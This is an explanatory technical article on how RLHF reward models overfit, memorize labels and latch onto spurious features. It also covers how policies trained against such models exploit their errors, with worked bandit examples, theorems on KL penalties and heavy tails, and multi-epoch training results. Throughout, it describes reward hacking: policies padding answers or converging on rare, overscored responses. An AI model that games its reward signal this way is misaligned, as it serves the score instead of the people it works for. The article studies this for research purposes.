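# Memorization and Overfitting in Reward Models, and What Policies Exploit

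## How reward models are trained and how policies use them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train language models for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or good tone. People compare responses, the network learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the network scores highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

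OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for most later recipes. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written, then trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of model outputs, and finally trained the policy against that reward model. Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

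The reward model learns to score responses from a limited set of comparisons, but the policy can generate almost any text. If the reward model scores some responses too highly, training can push the policy to produce more of them.

### From one preference pair to a score

Suppose a user asks how to keep rice from sticking to the pan. A language model produces two responses, and a labeller prefers the first. This adds a preference pair to the dataset, made up of a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Labellers often mark how strong their preference is, but Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most developers keep only the choice itself. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, and the developers dropped ties.

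To turn choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If the strength is the exponential of a score r, this becomes

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = exp(r_c) / (exp(r_c) + exp(r_r)) = σ(r_c − r_r),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The difference r_c − r_r is the margin. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeller's actual choice:

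loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r).

If the network scores the chosen rice answer at 1.2 and the rejected one at 0.4, the margin is 0.8, the predicted probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17. Each training step adjusts the network's weights to raise the chosen score relative to the rejected one, with a larger adjustment the more wrong the prediction was.

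The loss depends only on the margin between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The loss also never reaches zero, and a model that already orders a pair correctly can still lower it by widening the margin, so training does not stop by itself once the order is right.

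A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by a single linear layer, which computes the score from the model's internal state at the last token. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and was trained for one epoch, or one pass over the data, which is still the usual practice.

### What the policy does with the score

A policy that simply maximized the score could drift into text that no labeller ever judged. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model π0:

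J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

The expectation is over responses y sampled from the policy π. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y) − log π0(y) over the same responses. It grows quickly when the policy favours responses that the starting model π0 would hardly ever produce. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

This objective has an exact solution. Put both terms under one expectation and J(π) becomes −β times the average of log[π(y) / (π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]. Let Z be the sum of π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and define

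π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Then J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*, which is the starting model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score.

Because of the exponential, small reward errors on rare responses can come to dominate a policy's output. If a reward model scores some odd kind of response 0.2 too high, and the starting model writes that kind once in 10,000 samples, the optimal policy with β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of that response by about 55, so it appears in roughly half a percent of samples. With β = 0.02, the value in InstructGPT, the factor is about 22,000, and the odd response makes up more than two thirds of the output. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, and values of β are not directly comparable across projects because score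 scales differ between reward models.

Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π0(y)), up to a constant. A developer can put that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), removes the separate reward model but keeps the same data and much the same loss.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model, and it leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes n responses, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies this method to agents that operate a computer, using a reward model trained on human comparisons to pick the best of several plans for undoing harm. Best-of-n sampling can move the output only a limited distance from the starting model. If no two responses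 tie, the KL divergence from that model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, predicts the reward, and the difference between the actual and predicted reward is the advantage A. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because it can take several steps on one batch of answers, it computes the ratio ρ of each token's new probability to its old one and maximizes min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A). With ε = 0.2, as in InstructGPT, the objective stops increasing once a token with positive advantage is 20% more likely than it was when the policy wrote the batch. The clip limits how much the policy changes on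 each batch, while the KL penalty limits its total drift. InstructGPT's policies trained for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts, so each prompt came up about eight times, with no human labelling the answers.

A reward model that works well for choosing among candidate answers may work badly for PPO training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored 113 reward models on how often they picked the correct response out of four. These scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of using each model to choose among 16 candidate answers on other tasks. The correlation was much weaker in PPO runs with 17 reward models, where most of the decent reward models produced policies that performed similarly. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, and less sharply when the reward model had trained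 on different prompts from those in the PPO run.

### Where learned reward models remain in use in 2026

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes rule-based and verifier-based rewards as the dominant method for mathematics and logic, with learned reward models used for open-ended prompts. A program that compares an answer with the known solution, or runs tests on code, gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with such rewards, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible because a policy can find flaws in a learned score more easily. It acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be made checkable.

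*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model of the same name, describes a recipe that mixes the two. The developers used rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. For tasks without a checkable answer, they trained a generative reward model, a language model that compares each response with a fixed reference. They trained it on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above. For research reports, they used a language model that grades against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

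Judges of this last kind compete with scalar reward models. In the 2025 results of Malik and colleagues, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters led the table at 84.1, ahead of Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has since reported the opposite order on an average of four benchmarks, with 89.4 for a rubric-based judge and 84.3 for the strongest open scalar model. Replacing the scalar model with the judge in reinforcement learning also produced better policies. *C2* (2026) gives the usual reason for the shift to judges, which is that scalar models react to superficial features and do poorly outside their training domain. But judges also make errors, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even in frontier models, especially on coding by agents. When developers train a judge on preference pairs,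 as they did for Step 3.5 Flash, the judge also has the limits of those pairs.

### Four failures that are easy to confuse

Writers on reward models often treat several distinct problems as one. Lambert, for example, explains overfitting as the memorization of training examples. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, warn in a single sentence of models that overfit and memorize shortcuts. These problems often occur together, but each can occur alone, and they call for different remedies. A made-up dataset of cooking advice shows this.

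**Overfitting** means fitting the training pairs in ways that make predictions on unseen pairs worse. Suppose a developer has only 20 pairs. In each pair exactly one response mentions butter, and by luck that response was chosen in 15 of them. A model that learns to reward butter gives those responses a 75% chance of being chosen. On new pairs, where butter has no bearing on the choice, its average loss is 0.84, compared with 0.69 for giving each response a 50% chance. The model has not memorized any single pair, because removing any one of the 20 would leave almost the same rule. The pattern is an accident of the small sample and disappears with more pairs.

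**Memorization** concerns one pair at a time. Verhoeven and colleagues measure it as counterfactual memorization, which is the probability that models give to the correct label when the pair was in their training data, minus the probability when it was not. Suppose one prompt is about a regional dish that no other pair mentions. Models trained without the pair give its correct label a probability of 0.5, and models trained with it give 0.95, so the memorization is 0.45. If predictions on all the other pairs are no worse, this memorization is harmless. Verhoeven and colleagues cite earlier work in which memorization even helped models generalize.

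A **spurious feature** correlates with the preference label but isn't the reason for it. In the cooking data, people want advice that works, and cooks who know the answer also tend to write more, so the longer response wins 80% of the time in both the training pairs and new pairs from the same source. A model that scores only length is therefore right 80% of the time on both. It passes the ordinary test of generalization, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce the rule, but it fails when someone pads a bad answer.

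**Overoptimization** happens to the policy, and it can occur even when the reward model has memorized nothing. Suppose the responses in the data run from 50 to 200 words, and within that range people choose the more detailed answer because of its detail. A reward model that gives points in proportion to detail is rewarding a true cause of preference, and it predicts new pairs as well as old ones. But a policy that trains against it for long enough will write 3,000 words on how to boil rice. The score will still be rising at that length, even though readers stopped wanting more detail much earlier.

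Each failure needs its own test:

| Failure | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Overfitting | Loss on the training pairs against loss on unseen pairs from the same source |
| Memorization | Predictions for one pair by models that trained on it against predictions by models that did not |
| Spurious feature | Scores of responses that differ in the feature but not in quality |
| Overoptimization | The policy's score against the verdict of people, or of a larger "gold" reward model that stands in for them |

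### Why preference data are scarce and noisy

Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human comparison at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a language model costs less than a cent. A data contract of about $500,000 is considered small. Comparisons also become less useful over time, because they help most when the responses come from the current family of models, and a new generation of models writes differently.

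Datasets are correspondingly small. InstructGPT's reward model trained on 33,207 prompts, with rankings from about 40 contractors. Verhoeven and colleagues used two public datasets, PRISM (57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people) and an English-only part of Community (137,000 pairs from about 770 people). Each person in the Community subset contributed about 180 pairs on average, so it contains far fewer independent opinions than pairs.

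People also disagree about which response is better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers themselves agreed on only 73% of comparisons. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, and some from real differences in taste or from responses that are about equally good. Labels from language models are more consistent, but they reflect the judge's own biases, such as a bias toward long answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic data are the reverse.

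Agreement rates between labellers limit how accurately a reward model can predict labels it has not seen. Suppose two labellers judge each pair independently, with the same chance of preferring the first response. If the preference is equally strong for every pair, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that a given labeller chooses the majority's preferred response about 84% of the time. If some pairs are clear-cut and the rest are coin flips, the figure is only 72.6%. The best possible accuracy at predicting a single label is therefore between 73% and 84%. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. A reward model that gets 95% of such training pairs right must have memorized many labels that could not be predicted from the responses.

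## Theory of why a small preference dataset yields wrong rewards

A reward model that memorizes its training labels also memorizes the mistaken ones. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) calculates how much damage one mistaken label can do in a problem small enough to solve by hand. The problem is a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of choice between several options ("arms"), each with its own reward. Here the arms stand for possible responses to one prompt, and a policy assigns a probability to each arm.

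### One wrong label among 1,001

The three arms have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they prefer arm 1 to either of the others with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between arms 1 and 2, and one comparison between arms 1 and 3. The reward model is a table with one adjustable score per arm, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss.

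Arm 1 wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with arm 2. The loss on those comparisons is lowest when the margin r1 − r2 is log(731/269) = 1.00, which is the correct value. Arm 3 is compared only once, with arm 1, and the labeller prefers arm 3 with probability 0.27. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss on that pair is −log σ(r3 − r1), which keeps falling as r3 rises, and no other comparison limits arm 3's score. Maximum likelihood estimation, which minimizes the loss fully, therefore puts arm 3 infinitely far above arm 1. Gradient descent widens the margin slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, because the pair's gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

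Suppose training stops when the scores are 0, −1 and 4, and the starting policy picks arms 1 and 2 with probability 0.495 each and arm 3 with probability 0.01. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Only arm 1 is worth anything, so the policy's true average reward equals the probability of arm 1:

| KL coefficient β | Probability of arm 1 (true reward) | Probability of arm 3 | Average learned score |
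|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.46 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 3.92 |

One mislabelled pair is enough to produce the full pattern of overoptimization. As the penalty weakens, the true reward first rises, because the model has correctly learned that arm 1 beats arm 2, and then collapses. The learned score rises throughout.

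Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. For any dataset size n above 500, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fully trained model's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. A corollary shows that, with the same probability, a policy that picks the highest-scoring arm loses the entire reward of 1. In the construction, each comparison involves arm 3 with probability 1/n. The chance that exactly one of the n comparisons does so is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 0.36, and arm 3 wins that comparison with probability at least 0.26, so both happen with probability at least 0.09.

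The bound is quite loose for overfitting. Even if the single comparison comes out right, the model wrongly puts arm 1 infinitely far above arm 3, which should win 27% of new comparisons. The loss is unbounded for every dataset in which all the comparisons of arm 3 agree, and the chance of drawing such a dataset is about one half. A correct label does not harm the policy, because arm 1 still ranks first.

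### What the construction assumes

Coverage in this example remains extremely uneven as the dataset grows, because arm 3's share of the comparisons shrinks as 1/n. If the shares were fixed, a standard result would guarantee that the estimated scores converge to the true ones. The failure therefore comes from responses that the data barely cover, and a large dataset can contain such responses too. Zhu and colleagues present the example as a stand-in for models with about as many parameters as samples, and they note that more arms make failure close to certain. With ten rare arms compared once each, the chance that at least one of them wrongly beats arm 1 is 96%.

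The loss can become infinite only if the scores are also unbounded. If a developer limits them to the range from −5 to 5, the best fit puts arm 3 at 5, arm 1 near −4 and arm 2 at −5. The loss is then finite, but the order is still wrong, and a policy with a weak KL penalty still picks arm 3. Bounding the scores limits the size of the model's errors, which helps when the KL penalty is large enough to outweigh the remaining gap in scores.

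Finally, the table shares no information between arms, whereas a neural network shares information between responses. This difference changes the analysis enough that the last part of this section returns to it.

Zhu and colleagues call poor handling of rarely compared options the root cause of both overfitting and overoptimization. That seems too strong. Their conclusion allows that bias in the preference data may contribute as well as variance. For instance, the length rule in the earlier cooking example does not come from a shortage of comparisons.

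### Why stopping early helps

The bandit also suggests why the usual practice of training for one epoch works. Before training, all scores are equal, so the model gives each arm an even chance of winning any comparison. The derivative of −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) is then −1/2 with respect to the winner's score and +1/2 with respect to the loser's. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so each win adds a fixed amount to an arm's score and each loss subtracts the same amount. After one step on the whole dataset, each arm's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses.

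In the unlucky version of the example, arm 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, so its total (wins minus losses) is 461. Arm 2 has a total of −462, and arm 3, with its single undeserved win, has a total of 1. The policy picks arm 1 even without a KL penalty. An arm's total cannot exceed the number of times it was compared, so a rarely seen arm cannot score higher than one with many more wins than losses.

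The drawback of this protection is that scores after one step mix up how good a response is with how often labellers saw it. A response that wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons scores 100, while one that wins 20 out of 20 scores only 20, although the second is very probably better. In the example itself, arm 3 scores far above arm 2, although the two are equally worthless. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these scores may be far from the true rewards. Their own method, Iterative Data Smoothing, trains for longer and softens the labels as it goes.

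A real epoch consists of many small steps, but the outcome in the table is similar. With the learning rate of 0.01 that Zhu and colleagues used in their bandit simulations, one pass over the 1,001 comparisons leaves arm 1 near 0.5, arm 2 near −0.5 and arm 3 barely above zero. Arm 3 would overtake arm 1 only after about 60 passes. A network can fit a rare pair much sooner because every step changes weights that also affect the pair's score.

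### Small average error, large regret

A policy can perform very badly even when the reward model is very accurate on average. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, and the reward model is exactly right about every response except one, which deserves 0 but gets 1. If the starting model writes that response once in 10,000 samples, the mean squared error over its responses is 0.0001, which would look excellent in any test on such responses. But a policy that maximizes the score will write the bad response every time.

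The gap between the true reward of the best available policy and that of the policy actually obtained is called regret. To see how average error limits it, let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y. The average error under a new policy π is an average under the starting model π0 with each response reweighted by π/π0. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

|E_π[e]| ≤ C · √(E_π0[e²]), where C = √(E_π0[(π/π0)²]).

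The coverage coefficient C measures how much π concentrates on responses that π0 rarely produces. In the example, C is 100 and the root mean squared error is 0.01, so the bound is 1, which equals the actual error under π.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound of this form for rewards between 0 and 1. They also show that C is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in policy, so the two mismatches can compound. This fits the PPO results of Malik and colleagues on mismatched prompts and models, though those results don't test the bound. Nobody can compute the bound from preference data alone, because the squared error is measured against true rewards, and labellers report only choices.

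*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) showed that in the worst case no cleverer way of using the scores can avoid the loss, which an upper bound alone cannot establish. For every algorithm that draws responses from the starting model, reads their scores and picks an output, there is a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error ε² and a good policy that beats the algorithm by at least ¼ · √(C*ε²). C* is an upper limit on the square of the good policy's coverage coefficient. With C* = 10,000 and ε² = 0.0001, the loss is at least a quarter of the whole reward scale. The result proves that such cases exist but does not establish how common they are.

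Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling can perform optimally under demanding coverage conditions if n is well chosen, but that its output gets worse once n is too large. The rare response above shows why, since it appears in about 0.16% of batches of 16 but 63% of batches of 10,000, and best-of-n selects it whenever it appears.

A small preference dataset can yield wrong rewards even when all its labels are correct. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* with three responses, a, b and c, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset contains one comparison, which correctly ranks a above b. If a and b start out equally likely, the DPO loss is lowest for any policy that never writes b and sometimes writes a. A policy that splits its output evenly between a and the worthless c therefore fits the data perfectly.

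A KL penalty should discourage the policy from moving to such unseen responses, but it can be too weak. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four possible responses. The starting policy chooses a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of preference pairs. A fourth response, also worth 0, has the remaining probability. The model class contains only two reward functions, which differ in which rare response is worth 1.

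With n = 10, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit equally well, and training may return the wrong one. At β = 0.1, the policy then puts 94% of its probability on the worthless rare response, and every response in the data becomes less likely than before. A larger β doesn't solve the problem, because it also limits how far the policy can shift toward the safe response. No value of β gives the safe response more than 62.5%, although choosing it every time would have been a good policy. More data makes this example easier to handle, but the same paper contains a more elaborate one in which every β fails.

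Coverage also matters when developers choose which responses to have judged. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers a cheap judge that developers recalibrate against a limited number of true ratings. Its regret bound depends on how accurate the recalibration is on the rated responses and how well those responses cover a whole range of policies between the one the judge would produce and the ideal one. Ratings of the starting model's typical output may therefore miss the responses where the judge most needs correction.

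### Errors that a KL penalty does not contain

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that even a strict KL limit can fail to keep reward errors in check when the errors have heavy tails. In the paper's model, the learned reward U is the sum of the true value V and an error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability F(t) of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, so extreme values are rare but not negligible.

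The proof builds a policy by raising the total probability of responses with rewards above a high threshold t from F(t) to 10/t. Because each of those rewards exceeds t, together they contribute at least 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly (10/t) · log((10/t)/F(t)). If F(t) = 1/t³, this is about 0.16 at t = 1,000 and 0.0025 at t = 100,000, so the policy can get the same gain with almost no KL divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme responses. With the light tail F(t) = e^(−t), the divergence is about 10 at both thresholds.

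If V has light tails, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting model can gain almost nothing in V. The learned reward can then grow without limit while the true value stays where it began. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also fails, because with heavy tails the normalizing sum Z is infinite for every β.

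By contrast, if X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without bound. This result depends on independence. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where V follows a standard normal distribution and the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only middling responses have noisy scores. Selecting for ever higher scores then does not increase V, because the highest scores belong almost entirely to middling responses with large positive errors.

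It is doubtful how far the heavy-tail theorem applies to actual reward models. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and found an approximately normal distribution. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it can't rule out sequences with more extreme scores. The theorem also shows only that disastrous policies exist within the KL limit, and training may never find them. Experiments do show overoptimization with ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on true quality, which would break the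 independence condition.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large values of π/π0 more heavily. For order 2 it equals log E_π0[(π/π0)²], or twice the logarithm of the coverage coefficient C. In the example with F(t) = 1/t³, C² is roughly 100t, so it rises as the KL divergence falls, and a limit on it would rule out the extreme policies. Zhang and colleagues prove that any fixed Rényi limit keeps the gain in learned reward finite if the reward's tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to scale. They prove a similar bound for best-of-n sampling. These results bound the gain in learned reward but don't guarantee that the true value goes up. They also observe that open reward models usually look light-tailed on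 ordinary prompts, and for one set of experiments they had to create heavy-tailed rewards artificially.

### How the network shares information

In the bandit, each arm has its own score. In real preference data, most responses appear under a single prompt, and a table of scores would be useless for a new response. A reward model can score new text correctly only because training on one response changes weights that also determine the scores of others.

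With the same labels and loss function, sharing can make the wrong label in the bandit harmless or much worse. Suppose the network represents arms 2 and 3 so similarly that they must receive the same score. The wrong label is then pooled with 1,000 other comparisons, and the estimated margin moves from 1.00 to log(731/270), which still rounds to 1.00. If arm 3 instead has a feature that no other response has, its score can diverge to infinity as before, but other responses' scores are unaffected. If the feature is instead a phrase that also appears in thousands of responses outside the dataset, the one wrong label can raise all their scores.

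The theorems do not establish which of these happens in a large pretrained network. Zhu and colleagues give each arm a separate score, which rules out sharing between arms. Tang and colleagues assume a given average error, and Kwa and colleagues assume a distribution of errors. Huang, Zhan and colleagues allow the model to extrapolate to unseen responses, but they choose the two candidate reward functions by hand. In a real network, pretraining largely determines which responses count as similar, and therefore which features a few labels can affect. Identifying those features requires experiments on trained reward models.

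## What happens when reward models are trained for several epochs

In the bandit example, one pass over the data kept the mislabelled arm below the best one, while about 60 passes would have ranked it first. Nobody can calculate the equivalent number for a large network, so developers train reward models for different lengths of time to find it, with conflicting results. OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT overfit soon after the first epoch, whereas later groups trained for two, three or five epochs and often saw little drop in accuracy, and sometimes a gain.

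### InstructGPT and the one-epoch rule

Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on 64 prompts at a time, so one epoch took about 520 weight updates. With more epochs the model quickly overfitted, and the loss on validation pairs clearly rose. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered far less, since changing it by up to 50% gave similar results. The validation prompts came from customers with no prompts in the training set, so the model could not do well by recalling a particular customer's requests.

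The same team found that a reward model can overfit within a single epoch if the same responses recur across its training pairs. Their labellers ranked K responses to each prompt, which gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs. When the developers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one list, the model overfit in one pass because each response appeared in K − 1 pairs scattered through the epoch. With nine responses per prompt, each one can influence eight different updates.

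The pairs from one ranking also contain much of the same information. In a ranking of nine responses, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. If a labeller carelessly ranks a bad answer first, all eight pairs that include it repeat the mistake, and a network can lower its loss on all eight by learning to reward some odd phrase in that answer.

The remedy was to keep all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and average their losses. The network then scores each response once and is updated once for the whole ranking, which saves a lot of computation. Validation accuracy and validation loss both improved greatly. Grouping also changes how much weight each prompt gets and which pairs share an update, so the result doesn't prove that reuse alone caused the overfitting. Still, the amount of repetition in one epoch can differ considerably depending on how the developer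 builds the pairs.

Malik and colleagues list Meta's Llama 2 among the later recipes that also stop after one epoch. By 2025 developers could treat the rule as settled. In *RLBFF*, a recipe from NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained their Bradley-Terry model for one epoch because, they wrote, such models "are known to overfit" beyond that. One of the two papers they cite for this is *Iterative Data Smoothing*, the source of the bandit example, which also reports its own epoch curves and proposes a remedy.

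### Runs that went past one epoch

Malik and colleagues tested the rule directly while building RewardBench 2. They trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs, using three learning rates. Their Tulu dataset has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and their Skywork dataset has 80,000 pairs selected from existing collections. The table gives average benchmark scores from their first sweep.

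| Starting model and data | Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tulu pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

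Elsewhere in the same work, reward models with identical listed settings differ by about one point. The second epoch's gains of roughly three points in the first two rows are therefore probably real, while its gains of 1.1 and 0.3 points in the last two rows could be due to chance. A third epoch never improved on the second. At the highest learning rate, each additional epoch lowered the score by about three points.

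In all five set-ups, the mathematics score was lower after three epochs than after one, by between 0.5 and 9.3 points, a loss that can't be seen in the averages. The smallest drop was a single prompt out of 183. The largest was in the Qwen model, which had the best mathematics score after one epoch. Malik and colleagues found that this score depends mostly on the starting model, so longer training may weaken an ability that did not come from the preference data.

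They also point out that eight of their eighteen best models had trained for two epochs. Each of the eighteen is the best model from runs with different settings for one combination of starting model and dataset. If the second epoch made no difference, and they had tried one and two epochs equally often, about nine of the eighteen would have trained for two. The count is good evidence that the second epoch didn't hurt much, but it isn't evidence that it helped.

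The effect on policies depended on how Malik and colleagues used the scores. They compared two reward models trained on the Tulu pairs at the highest learning rate, one for a single epoch and one for three:

| Measure | One epoch | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 score | 55.6 | 49.8 |
| Best-of-16 sampling, average task score | 51.5 | 48.0 |
| PPO, average task score | 60.7 | 60.2 |

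The starting policy scored 54.1 on the tasks in the PPO row, so both reward models clearly improved it, and the extra epochs made almost no difference. Malik and colleagues conclude that training a reward model for several epochs does not inherently hurt a policy. But their PPO scores come from each policy's best checkpoint during training. A policy that improved and then collapsed would get the same score as one that stayed good, so these results can't rule out errors that a policy exploits only after long training. In best-of-16 sampling, the drop was 3.5 points, several times the 0.6-point difference between two reward models with the same listed settings.

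In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) normally trained reward models until accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, which took one or two epochs. To study how predictions change during training, they also trained for five epochs on each of three datasets, and they mention in passing that held-out accuracy did not fall significantly. Some of the ensemble studies discussed later also trained for five epochs.

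The five-epoch result is less surprising given how little those models learned. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to open questions, the standard reward model was right on 61.5% of held-out pairs, where guessing gives 50%. From the second epoch to the fifth, the margins on most training pairs stayed near zero and hardly changed, so the model had not memorized most of those pairs. Singhal and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and this may have limited how much their models could memorize.

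Wang and colleagues trained the generative reward model in their RLBFF recipe for three epochs rather than the usual one, but the recipe doesn't show that a second or third epoch helps. The checkpoint they list as best came at step 170. At 128 prompts per step, the model had by then seen about 21,800 of roughly 33,000 examples, none of them twice. Even a repeated example leads to new text, because the model learns by reinforcement learning and writes eight attempts for each prompt. In each attempt, it reads a response and a principle, such as clarity, reasons in writing about whether the response satisfies the principle, and ends with yes or no.

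### Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same

Ouyang and colleagues reported that validation loss worsened with extra epochs, whereas Malik and colleagues and Singhal and colleagues reported accuracy. The two measures can diverge because accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, while the loss also depends on the size of the margin.

Suppose a reward model orders 70 of 100 held-out pairs correctly, and every pair has a margin of the same size m. The average loss is

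0.7 · log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.3 · log(1 + e^m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.3m.

The loss is lowest at m = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, where it equals 0.61. At m = 1.8 it is back up to 0.69, the same as for a model that assigns each response a probability of 0.5. At m = 3 it is 0.95. Accuracy is 70% at all three values of m.

More epochs tend to make margins too large because training fits them to the network's accuracy on the training pairs. If the network has memorized enough labels to order 95 of 100 training pairs correctly, the margin that minimizes its training loss is log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. It still orders only 70% of new pairs correctly, so the 95% probability implied by that margin is far too high for them.

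Supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate example answers, shows a similar split. Ouyang and colleagues trained that stage of InstructGPT for 16 epochs. Its validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but human ratings of its answers kept improving. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same pattern in current models. With 5,000 training examples, validation loss was lowest by about two epochs and then rose steadily until epoch eight, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. A judge's scores for the models' answers held steady or rose over the same period.

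That is a reason not to worry too much about a rising loss, but the comparison with reward models is only approximate. A policy trained under a KL penalty responds to the size of the scores as well as their order, through the factor exp(r/β). If a bad response scores 0.85 above a good one and β is 0.5, the policy multiplies the odds in favour of the bad one by about 5.5. If the gap grows to 3, the factor is about 400.

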